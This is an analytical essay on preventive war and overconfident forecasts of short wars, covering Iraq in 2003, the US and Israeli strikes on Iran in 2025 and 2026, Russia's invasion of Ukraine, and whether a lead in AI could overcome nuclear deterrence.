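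A government that expects a short war with small losses should therefore be more willing to attack on weak evidence, even if it reasons perfectly. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against a state that was not arming.

In a related model that Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe published in 2016, a nuclear programme takes years and the rival sees its progress imperfectly. The rival tolerates the programme while it seems far from success, and becomes more likely to attack as its estimate of the remaining time falls. If that estimate is wrong, the rival may start a war over a bomb that is still years away, or fail to attack before one is finished. American analysts expected the Soviet Union and China to get the bomb later than they did, and predicted an Iraqi bomb far too early.

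Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the Iraq War in a guest post on the blog The Duck of Minerva. The theory explains why Iraq's denials were so unconvincing, since a country with hidden weapons would have issued the same ones. It explains the last months before the invasion less well. Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. If uncertainty had been the main problem, a few more months of inspections would have been an easy way to reduce it. American officials argued against waiting, saying that Iraq had deceived inspectors before and that an army could not stay in the desert indefinitely.

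The political scientist David Lake, who wrote a response to the post, had argued earlier that bargaining theory explains only part of this war. In his view, both governments ignored information that contradicted their existing beliefs, and Washington gave little thought to what governing Iraq would cost. Debs and Monteiro's model explains why a careful government might have attacked, but the record of those months suggests that Washington was not very careful.

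### "I doubt six months"

Many American officials also thought that war had become easier to win. During the 1990s they spoke of a "revolution in military affairs". They expected satellites, drones and radar to find enemy forces, computer networks to send those positions to commanders within minutes, and guided bombs to hit the targets with few misses. A small, fast force could then beat a large army. Soviet officers had described something like this in the 1980s, and Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, promoted the idea in Washington. The war in Afghanistan seemed to confirm it in 2001, when small teams of American special forces, working with Afghan militias and calling in air strikes, drove the Taliban from power in about two months.

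Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, pressed his generals to plan for Iraq on this basis. An older war plan had called for some 400,000 troops or more, but the ground force that invaded was less than half that size. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called the figure "wildly off the mark".

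On 7 February 2003 Rumsfeld told American troops in Italy that no one could know how long the war would last, but that it could last "six days, six weeks. I doubt six months." The invasion began on 20 March and Baghdad fell on 9 April. On 1 May, when about 140 American troops had died, Bush announced the end of major combat operations. The last American troops left in December 2011, 105 months after the invasion. By then the war had killed nearly 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

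Rumsfeld was right about the war he had in mind, against the Iraqi army. The political scientist Stephen Biddle later argued that even this victory owed as much to the Iraqis' poor training as to American technology, so the same weapons might have looked less decisive against a more skilful army. But the most serious mistake was about what would follow the fall of Baghdad. Sensors that could find a tank column could not identify an insurgent in a crowd, and the invading force was too small to stop looting or guard the arms depots that supplied the insurgency. The American occupation authority then dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without pay.

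In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which speaks for all the American intelligence agencies, had warned the government that Iraq was a deeply divided society whose factions might well fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it. The agencies were largely right about the aftermath, though they had been very wrong about the weapons.

### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Iran, unlike Iraq in 2003, had a large nuclear programme that inspectors had measured. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons and would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody had shown that Iran was building a bomb. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believed that it had stopped work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some outside experts thought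 it had secretly continued parts of the effort. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reports that the American agencies estimated at the time that Iran would need about three to six months to build a bomb if it decided to.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have a nuclear weapon within months. On 22 June American forces struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and the fighting stopped two days later. The military campaign went almost as planned. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iran's retaliation was limited.

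President Trump said that the strikes had obliterated the programme. Within days, MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) and other reports disclosed that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at only a few months. The agencies later raised their estimate, saying Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon, which is three to nine months longer than the earlier range. Robert Johnson had expected an attack on China's nuclear sites to cause a delay of four or five years.

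The estimates were low because Iran still had its uranium. The IAEA believed that about half of the most highly enriched stock was in tunnels at Isfahan. A country with that much material can finish enriching it in one hidden plant, given enough time, without rebuilding a whole industry.

### "This is not Iraq"

On 28 February 2026, two days after the last round of talks with Iran in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked again. Israel's defence minister called the strikes "pre-emptive", but neither government produced good evidence that Iran was about to attack them. Trump had warned that Iran was developing missiles that could hit the United States, but US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need until 2035 to develop them.

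The stated aims were broad, and they changed. On the first day Trump spoke of bringing down the Iranian government. Two days later the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave a shorter list: "destroy the missile threat, destroy the navy, no nukes" (Sherman 2026, *How long will the Iran war last?*). Vice-President JD Vance named only the last of these. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, reopening it became another aim.

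Most forecasts were for a war lasting weeks. Trump wrote on the first day that the bombing would continue "throughout the week or, as long as necessary", according to ABC News (2026), and then spoke of four to five weeks. The Pentagon expected four to six weeks, as Judson reported in *Pentagon sees Iran war lasting up to six weeks, Trump aide says* (2026). "This is not Iraq," Hegseth said on 2 March. "This is not endless." On 11 March, Trump told a rally in Kentucky that the war had been over in the first hour.

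The first truce came on 7 April, after five and a half weeks. The Pentagon's forecast would have been accurate if the truce had lasted, but Iran kept disrupting traffic through the strait and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. A memorandum to end the war, signed on 17 June, collapsed on 8 July when Iran attacked merchant ships. The two sides were still exchanging fire around the Gulf in early December 2026, more than nine months after the first strikes.

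The Pentagon put the cost of the Iran war at $48.3 billion by 13 November, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). That covers operations and the replacement of munitions and equipment, but not damage to American bases. Xinhua's *Iran war bill reaches 48.3 bln USD* (2026) cites $5 billion to $15 billion for the damage to the bases, and an estimate of $38 billion for the war up to 1 August. The fighting has killed or wounded thousands of people, and the Pentagon acknowledges 23 American deaths. The United States used about two-thirds of its stock of Patriot interceptor missiles between February and July. Voters blamed the Republican party for the war and for high fuel prices, and the party lost control of Congress in November.

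### What the bombing achieved

The opening strikes were among the most successful surprise attacks in modern history, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of his senior officials on the first morning. American forces soon sank most of Iran's larger warships. By the second week Iran was launching about a tenth as many missiles and drones as on the first day, but that was still enough to keep most tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz.

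The government also survived. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within ten days. Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with the finding, reported that the National Intelligence Council had concluded in February that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign would be likely to bring a new government to power, even if the attack killed the current leadership. Trump still declared "total regime change" in April. As in 2003, the president went to war despite warnings from intelligence agencies that military success might not produce the intended political result.

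The war did not change the estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb either. In May 2026 American intelligence still put it at nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald. This was partly because American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces and Iran's leaders, and partly because the remaining material was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. Officials had considered sending troops into the tunnels to fetch it.

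The estimate may be too pessimistic about what the attacks achieved. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that Iran had lost the air defences it would need to protect an attempt to build a bomb quickly. David Albright, a former UN inspector, pointed out that Israel had killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, which makes it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how well Iran could build or defend a weapon, and Rubio's depends on someone noticing that Iran had started building one.

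### What inspectors can still see

Before June 2025 the IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. In the months before the report, inspectors had visited only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the power station at Bushehr. They had not seen Iran's workshops for making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since 2021.

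Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency's inspectors have never entered. They were due to examine it in June 2025 but cancelled when Israel attacked. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Iran may have been moving the stock, or the traffic may only have come from people working there.

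The United States and Israel therefore began the 2026 war with much less information than they had in 2025. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the stockpile was intact. But PBS reported, from an IAEA report issued just before the attack, that the agency could not account for it.

Iran explained its refusal to the IAEA in February 2026, saying that normal inspections were inconsistent with its security while it was under threat. An inspector's report on where the uranium is could also show an attacker where to strike. In November Iran repeated that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The same month, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant (Reuters,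 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*, 2026).

In Debs and Monteiro's model, this is the dangerous situation. Iran might be secretly enriching uranium or doing nothing, and it now has no safe way to show which. Any government that was willing to attack on suspicion in 2026 now has more reason to be suspicious.

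### Artificial intelligence in the targeting

The American armed forces had used AI to find targets before the Iran war. In February 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used image-recognition software to help pick out targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to a study that year from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people, using a system called Maven, could roughly match the work of some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The chief technology officer of Palantir, the company behind much of Maven, said in March 2026 that people would remember the Iran war as the first large combat operation in which AI played a central role. He was describing his own company's product, so the remark is weak evidence of how much difference it made.

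All of this concerns how the United States fought. American and Israeli leaders said they attacked because of Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles, the armed groups it supports and its killing of protesters. Accounts of Trump's decision stress Netanyahu's lobbying and the Israeli intelligence he supplied. A lead in AI is not among these reasons. Planners who could process targets faster may have been more willing to promise a war of four to six weeks, but the public record does not show this.

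Faster targeting would have helped least with the problems that prolonged the war. The United States could already hit far more than Iran could defend, but it could not reach uranium under a mountain or destroy every cheap drone that might hit a tanker.

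## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine with a plan that allowed ten days for the main fighting. The war is still going on after more than four years and nine months, longer than the First World War lasted. Russian leaders expected little resistance. Some scholars think they also believed their opportunity was shrinking, because Ukraine was growing stronger and moving closer to the West. American officials expected a quick Russian victory too, so the habits of a closed government explain only part of the mistake.

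### The ten-day plan

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives the fullest account of the plan. It relies on captured Russian orders and Ukrainian military data, much of it secret. Two of the four authors helped direct Ukraine's defence, and they present it as testimony, without citations.

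According to one captured schedule, the 1st Guards Tank Army would be mopping up scattered Ukrainian units by the tenth day. Russia's security services would then take charge, and Russia expected to be ready to annex the country by August. Russia planned to take Kyiv much sooner. An Oxford study, *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), infers a target of two days from a text that the state news agency RIA Novosti released by accident. Russia had apparently meant to proclaim a new world order on 26 February.

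In mid-February American officials estimated that Russia had up to 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine, including separatist fighters. Russia planned for its main force to drive south from Belarus to Kyiv while a second group from the Bryansk region surrounded the city from the east. Other forces would advance from Crimea and western Russia, partly to trap Ukrainian troops in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had fought Russian-backed forces since 2014. Ukraine expected the main attack there and kept around half of its combat brigades in the area. North of Kyiv, Russian troops outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

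The army's main job was to create shock. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, had lists of Ukrainians to kill, intimidate or recruit. Once the government had gone, pro-Russian members of parliament would form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance. Regions that refused to cooperate would lose electricity, water and money. Russia's first missile strikes spared power stations and railways because the occupiers would need them.

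### What Moscow believed

The FSB began planning the occupation in July 2021, using large surveys which suggested that most Ukrainians were politically apathetic, distrusted their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. But RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* notes a warning sign in the same research, which found that Kyiv was markedly different, with high trust in civil society. Putin had his own reasons to expect a welcome. He wrote in an essay that July that Ukrainians and Russians belonged to one civilisation, which historical mistakes had divided.

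Russia's generals were also confident. Russia had spent more than a decade modernising its armed forces, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told British officers that its conventional forces had reached parity with those of the United States. Russian planners assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops. But many Ukrainian civilians had military training, because low pay had driven large numbers of soldiers out of the army since 2014.

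Russia expected to win too quickly for foreign help to matter. After massing troops on the border in the spring of 2021, it concluded that it could prepare an invasion faster than the West could respond. It had also won quickly in Georgia in 2008 and in Crimea in 2014, and *A More Perfect Peace*, a US Army War College article, describes the 2022 invasion as an attempt to repeat those successes.

Very few people could challenge these beliefs. Even deputy heads of branches in the general staff learned of the invasion only days before it began. According to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, the head of the foreign intelligence service asked Putin for more time to prepare, and Putin refused. Zabrodskyi and colleagues consider the lack of any fallback more damaging than the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society. They found no sign that anyone had asked what would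 happen if a central assumption was wrong.

Most Russian units received their orders a day or less before they crossed the border. They lacked food, fuel and current maps, and many soldiers drove into towns with unloaded weapons. Helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airfield, outside Kyiv, but Ukrainian artillery and a counterattack drove them off. By the third day Russian commanders could see that the plan had failed. Russian forces left the Kyiv region around the beginning of April.

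Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have worked if Russia had carried it out competently. Melitopol and Kherson, in the south, fell with very little fighting. At Mariupol, where the Russians had expected a hard battle, they adapted faster and eventually took the city. But the secrecy that gave Russia its 12-to-1 advantage near Kyiv also left its troops unprepared, so it probably could not have achieved surprise without confusion among its own forces.

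### Western forecasts of a quick Russian victory

On 5 February 2022 American newspapers reported official assessments that Russia could take Kyiv within days. That week General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours. On the day of the invasion, American officials told *Newsweek* they expected Kyiv to fall within days and resistance to collapse soon afterwards.

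Some analysts outside government also thought Ukraine had little chance. On 21 January, Samuel Charap and Scott Boston of the RAND Corporation argued in *Foreign Policy* that Western weapons would make no real difference to Ukraine because Russia's advantages were so large. In March, Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight. In May, Senator Angus King reminded him that officials had told senators Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks.

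Western governments shared Russia's forecast of the first two weeks but were more realistic about the occupation that would follow. On 24 January the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned Moscow that an invasion would be "a painful, violent and bloody business". Many officials, who had seen the insurgency that followed the fall of Baghdad, expected a long one in Ukraine after its army's defeat.

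French and Ukrainian intelligence made a different mistake by assuming that Putin saw the same odds of success as they did. The French thought that conquering Ukraine would harm Russia so much that Putin would choose another course, as Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022. Ukrainian analysts judged that the Russian force north of Kyiv was too small to isolate and capture the city, so they thought the force was a diversion. Both were largely right about the Russian army. The Americans overrated it but had good intelligence about Putin's plans and correctly predicted the invasion.

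### Was it a preventive war?

In *Putin's Preventive War*, the political scientist Barry Posen argues that Russia had a preventive motive, because Ukrainian membership of NATO, the Western military alliance, would have permanently shifted the balance of power against it. As the United States and its allies trained and armed Ukraine, Putin probably concluded that he had little time left to prevent this with acceptable losses. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, similarly said that the trend would only have made a military option harder.

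The fear that Ukraine would become harder to attack had some basis. Since 2014 Ukraine had created several new artillery brigades and rebuilt its air defences. It set up a unified Territorial Defence Force in January 2022, and its navy was due to receive its first battalion of Neptune anti-ship missiles that April.

*Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Smith 2024) applies the commitment problem to both governments, neither of which could trust the other to keep a settlement. Ukraine could have offered to stay neutral, but a later government with a stronger army might have abandoned neutrality. Russia could have promised to leave a neutral Ukraine alone, but it had given Ukraine security assurances in 1994 and seized Crimea twenty years later. Giving up territory or weapons would have left Ukraine less able to resist further demands.

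*The bargaining framework and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Wolford, 2024) introduces the collection that includes Smith's article. Wolford separates explanations based on costly war from those based on costly peace, and argues that the bargaining framework helps scholars rule out causes as well as propose them. A commitment problem can explain why a settlement would have been hard to reach, but it doesn't show that Putin wanted one.

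James Goldgeier and Brian Taylor think Putin wanted control of Ukraine. In *Correspondence* (2026), an exchange with Posen, they point out that no American president after George W. Bush had shown interest in bringing Ukraine into NATO. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, told Putin before the invasion that Ukraine would not join in the next thirty years. Putin had denied for years that Ukrainians were a separate nation, and he reportedly rejected settlements that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO, at the start of the war and again in 2025. Posen replies that the war probably had several causes, and that great powers rarely stay calm when a strong alliance moves towards them.

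Putin's personal rule made it easier for him to act on either motive. In *Crisis bargaining, domestic politics and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, De Vogel and Sun (2024) find that the structure of his regime had removed the usual domestic restraints on starting a war.

Putin's rejection of settlements suggests that a promise of neutrality would not have stopped him. It is weaker evidence against a commitment problem, since a leader who distrusts promises has no reason to accept one. The invasion plan is better evidence of his aims, because a government that wanted only a neutral neighbour had no need to annex the country, screen its population in camps or bring in Russian teachers to re-educate Ukrainians. Conquest would also have ended any danger from Ukraine, but these measures fit Putin's ideas about the Ukrainian nation much more closely than a security motive.

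The two sides are closer on timing than they appear. Goldgeier and Taylor argue that Putin acted partly because he saw growing evidence that he was losing Ukraine politically. That is also a closing window, though he stood to lose influence over Ukraine rather than Russia's security. Posen accepts, in Russia Matters' extract *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), that his theory cannot explain exactly when a war starts. Fear of decline helps to explain why Putin did not wait another decade. His ideology explains what he wanted and why he thought he could get it easily, since he believed that most Ukrainians would accept Russian rule. Because he expected to win in ten days, even a modest fear of the future could have been enough for him to choose war.

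The invasion worsened Russia's strategic position in the way Putin had said he feared. Finland joined NATO in 2023, which more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, and Sweden followed in 2024.

### Drones and the speed of attack

Before 2022, it was reasonable to think that drones would help an attacker win quickly. In 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences, and won the war in 44 days. Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones also hit Russian columns in the first weeks of the invasion. But once Russia had organised its jamming and air defences, Ukraine could no longer use drones like the TB2 over much of the front.

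Small, cheap drones changed how the war was fought. In the first months both armies used them mainly to find targets for artillery. About 90 per cent of drones in use were lost, but the armies could replace the cheap ones. Later both sides produced them by the million and flew them, loaded with explosives, into vehicles and individual soldiers. Drone crews can now find and hit troops many kilometres behind the front, so an army that gathers tanks for a breakthrough may lose them before the attack begins. Soldiers often advance in groups of two or three, on foot or on motorcycles. Drones thus favour the defender, as Bloch had argued the magazine rifle would.

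Zabrodskyi and colleagues attribute the failure of the attack on Kyiv mostly to the massed fire of two artillery brigades, so drones do not explain it. Drones mattered more in later years, when they kept offensives slow even after both armies had learned from their early mistakes.

Drones can still make a surprise attack on a few valuable targets very effective. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries hidden inside Russia, and destroyed or damaged long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. The raid was one of the most successful of the war, but it did not move the front line.

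### The war in late 2026

In November 2026, hackers gave journalists death records from Russia's state statistics agency. According to Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026), the records show that at least 490,000 Russian soldiers had died by the end of September. Including deaths not yet registered, Mediazona estimates the total at about 700,000, more than three times the size of the force that gathered for the invasion.

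Figures for Ukraine are less certain. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reported that Zelensky said in July 2026 that about 50,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died on the battlefield, but this figure is almost certainly too low. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, cites a BBC figure of 200,000 dead and a volunteer project that lists nearly 100,000 killed and almost as many missing.

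Russia still occupies large parts of eastern and southern Ukraine, but its advance has stopped for now. In the last week of November it lost slightly more ground than it gained, for the sixth reporting period in a row (Jomini of the West, 2026, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*). Russia is bombing power stations and bridges, while Ukraine strikes targets as far away as Moscow and St Petersburg. Zelensky has offered a ceasefire along the current front. The Kremlin still demands the parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that its army has failed to capture.

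In *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*, Culverwell (2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe calls the war "virtually a strategic stalemate". Ratcliffe says that Putin has in effect promised a Ukrainian collapse this winter and is receiving a much rosier account of the war than American intelligence supports. American officials misjudged this war badly at the start, but the recent movement of the front supports Ratcliffe's assessment.

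## Whether leadership in AI could decide a war

The argument that AI could decide a war between great powers rests mostly on weapons nobody has built, whereas the governments in the earlier cases counted on armies, fleets and bombs they already had. According to the argument, AI would become good enough at AI research to speed it up. The first country to reach that point would pull ahead of its rivals and turn its lead into enough military power to defeat even states with nuclear weapons. By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, strong evidence that it could break into computer networks, and very little evidence that it could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

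### From Bostrom to Amodei

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as one large enough to allow complete world domination. His answer depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the size of the front-runner's lead. If the change takes a few weeks, a project with a six-month lead will finish before anyone else has started, but the same lead hardly matters if the change takes decades, because rivals have time to copy what works.

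Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in a year or less. He compared the resulting military gap to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with better technology routed a large Iraqi army. He wrote that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He did not think nuclear deterrents would survive it, since better sensors might find submarines and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles.

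Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly", their name for a decisive strategic advantage, could also overcome those deterrents. It might do this by using sensors to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, locating every mobile missile launcher, or shooting down retaliatory missiles. They think trying to gain such a monopoly would be dangerous, partly because rivals would try to sabotage the attempt.

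In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But he thinks democracies should slow down on their own only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows. He agrees with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei argues that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

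### A lead in what?

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, replies at length to that sentence about drones. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei doesn't explain how a lead in AI would produce military domination. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, more factories or more AI in daily use. Someone still has to find the minerals for the drones, build the drones and train the units that fly them.

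Bauschard argues that a military advantage depends on a specific gap in what one side can do to the other. If Chinese AI could break into American weapons and the Americans could neither detect the intrusion nor recover from it, China would have a serious advantage whichever country had the better model. He would also want to know whether the gap would outlast the next model release.

Bauschard is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. Amodei addresses this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he says China would be able to dominate "even if" its projects avoided the risk of losing control.

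### Does the leader pull away?

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company running 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. This would multiply the research workforce by about a million. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The gap between a million and ten leaves room for bottlenecks, such as the chips and time that experiments need.

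Amodei says that something like this has begun. He says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. He can see inside one of the leading companies, and he uses the claim to argue for slowing down, which has no obvious commercial benefit, but the cause he gives for the acceleration is still one executive's judgement.

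Faster research doesn't by itself put the leader further ahead, because rivals may speed up too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, estimates the American advantage at about nine to one in computing power but only a few months in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Since doubling the number of chips does not double the speed of research, he thinks this might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI.

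At that rate the American company would gain about eleven months on its rival every year. That is not much by the standards of military technology. But if AI had already made research ten times faster in both countries, those eleven months would contain about nine years of progress at the old speed. The danger Aschenbrenner describes therefore depends much more on the general acceleration than on the size of the American lead.

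The leader could also lose its advantage to theft or copying. Parrack warns that China could make up much of the gap overnight by stealing a finished model or training its own models on the outputs of American ones, and that American companies are not on course to keep out spies working for a government. Accidents can also slow a leader down. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

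So far the followers have stayed fairly close, at least in cyber ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will also match the larger jumps that closed models have made since. On this evidence, AI research may well be accelerating, but it is much less clear that one country is pulling away.

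### Why nuclear weapons are the hardest test

James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the model of preventive war, wrote about AI thirty years later in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that two states can each destroy the other's cities whatever happens on the battlefield. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do that much harm to the enemy's people, so the country with more soldiers and factories usually had the advantage.

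North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country that weak would have been almost helpless without a powerful ally. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but it can't safely invade or make the North Korean government give up its bombs. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

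To escape this position, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop nearly all the weapons they launched. Fearon admits he cannot rule out every imaginable AI capability, and he has no defence to offer against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, because no policy could protect a country against such an opponent.

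### A disarming first strike

An attacker cannot rehearse a first strike against the real target, and must find and destroy submarines, lorry-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. To see how reliable each part of the attack must be, suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Weapons expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
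|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

In practice the failures would be connected, since one software fault or wrong assumption could let dozens of weapons survive. The attacker also wouldn't know which row of the table applied. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of steps have to work and there are no real tests to learn from. A simulation would depend on the same assumptions the attacker needs to check.

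Edward Geist, in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that finding an enemy's missiles is hard partly for mathematical reasons. An attacker has to combine reports from satellites, radar, sonar and other instruments into one picture, a task engineers call sensor fusion. To do this, its computers must work out which readings come from the same object. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair up the readings, and with twenty objects there are more than two billion billion. Computers can match two sets of readings without checking every pairing, but for three or more sets, no known method is fast in every case.

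Geist concludes that no computer could solve the version of this problem an attacker would face in a first strike, however intelligent the program. The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys, and AI should help by producing more convincing deceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues list such a "fog of war machine" as a possible superweapon, but it would probably be more useful to a state hiding its missiles than to one trying to find them.

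A good answer to the mathematical argument is that many problems of this kind have approximate solutions that work well in practice. Delivery companies plan their routes every day without finding the shortest one. But a first strike needs a far better solution than a delivery company does, and the opponent is trying to make the problem hard. A more serious objection is that AI might give the attacker better information instead of better calculations. If a tiny drone were following every launcher, as Aschenbrenner imagines, there would be little left to calculate. The attacker would still have to build thousands of these drones and get them into place without anyone noticing.

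Fearon's argument also depends on how the defender would respond. A worried state could hide weapons on the seabed or inside its rival's territory. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could hunt them.

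These measures take time, and a state will adopt them only if it knows about the threat. Fearon's case is weakest here, because a very fast advance might give the rival no warning. His conclusion also applies only to states whose forces are arranged to survive an attack, so a small arsenal kept in a few known places would be in more danger. He accepts that states might take hurried and dangerous steps to protect their weapons. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if its odds of success improve, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

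### Near-perfect missile defence

A missile shield has to work the first time, and no country can test one against a full-scale attack. Fearon thinks the defender's task is even harder than the attacker's in a first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys are much cheaper than interceptors. A state could also avoid the shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country or delivering them to its ports underwater. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia for its 2025 raid on bomber bases.

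Fearon discusses first strikes and missile defence separately, but an attacker might combine them. In the example above, a strike with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon had a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. If a shield then stopped nine out of ten of any surviving weapons, the chance of suffering no retaliation would rise to 82 per cent. Progress in both fields could therefore threaten a deterrent sooner than progress in either alone. The 82 per cent figure would be a guess, though, and even if it were right, the attacker would still face about a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city, not counting the risk from any weapons smuggled in.

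### Cyber power

A state might try to disable a rival's nuclear forces by attacking the computers and communications that control them. Fearon expects most such damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up immediately by bombing the rival or overthrowing its government. Nuclear states already keep much of this equipment off outside networks and could isolate it further. They could also send orders in codes that exist only on paper.

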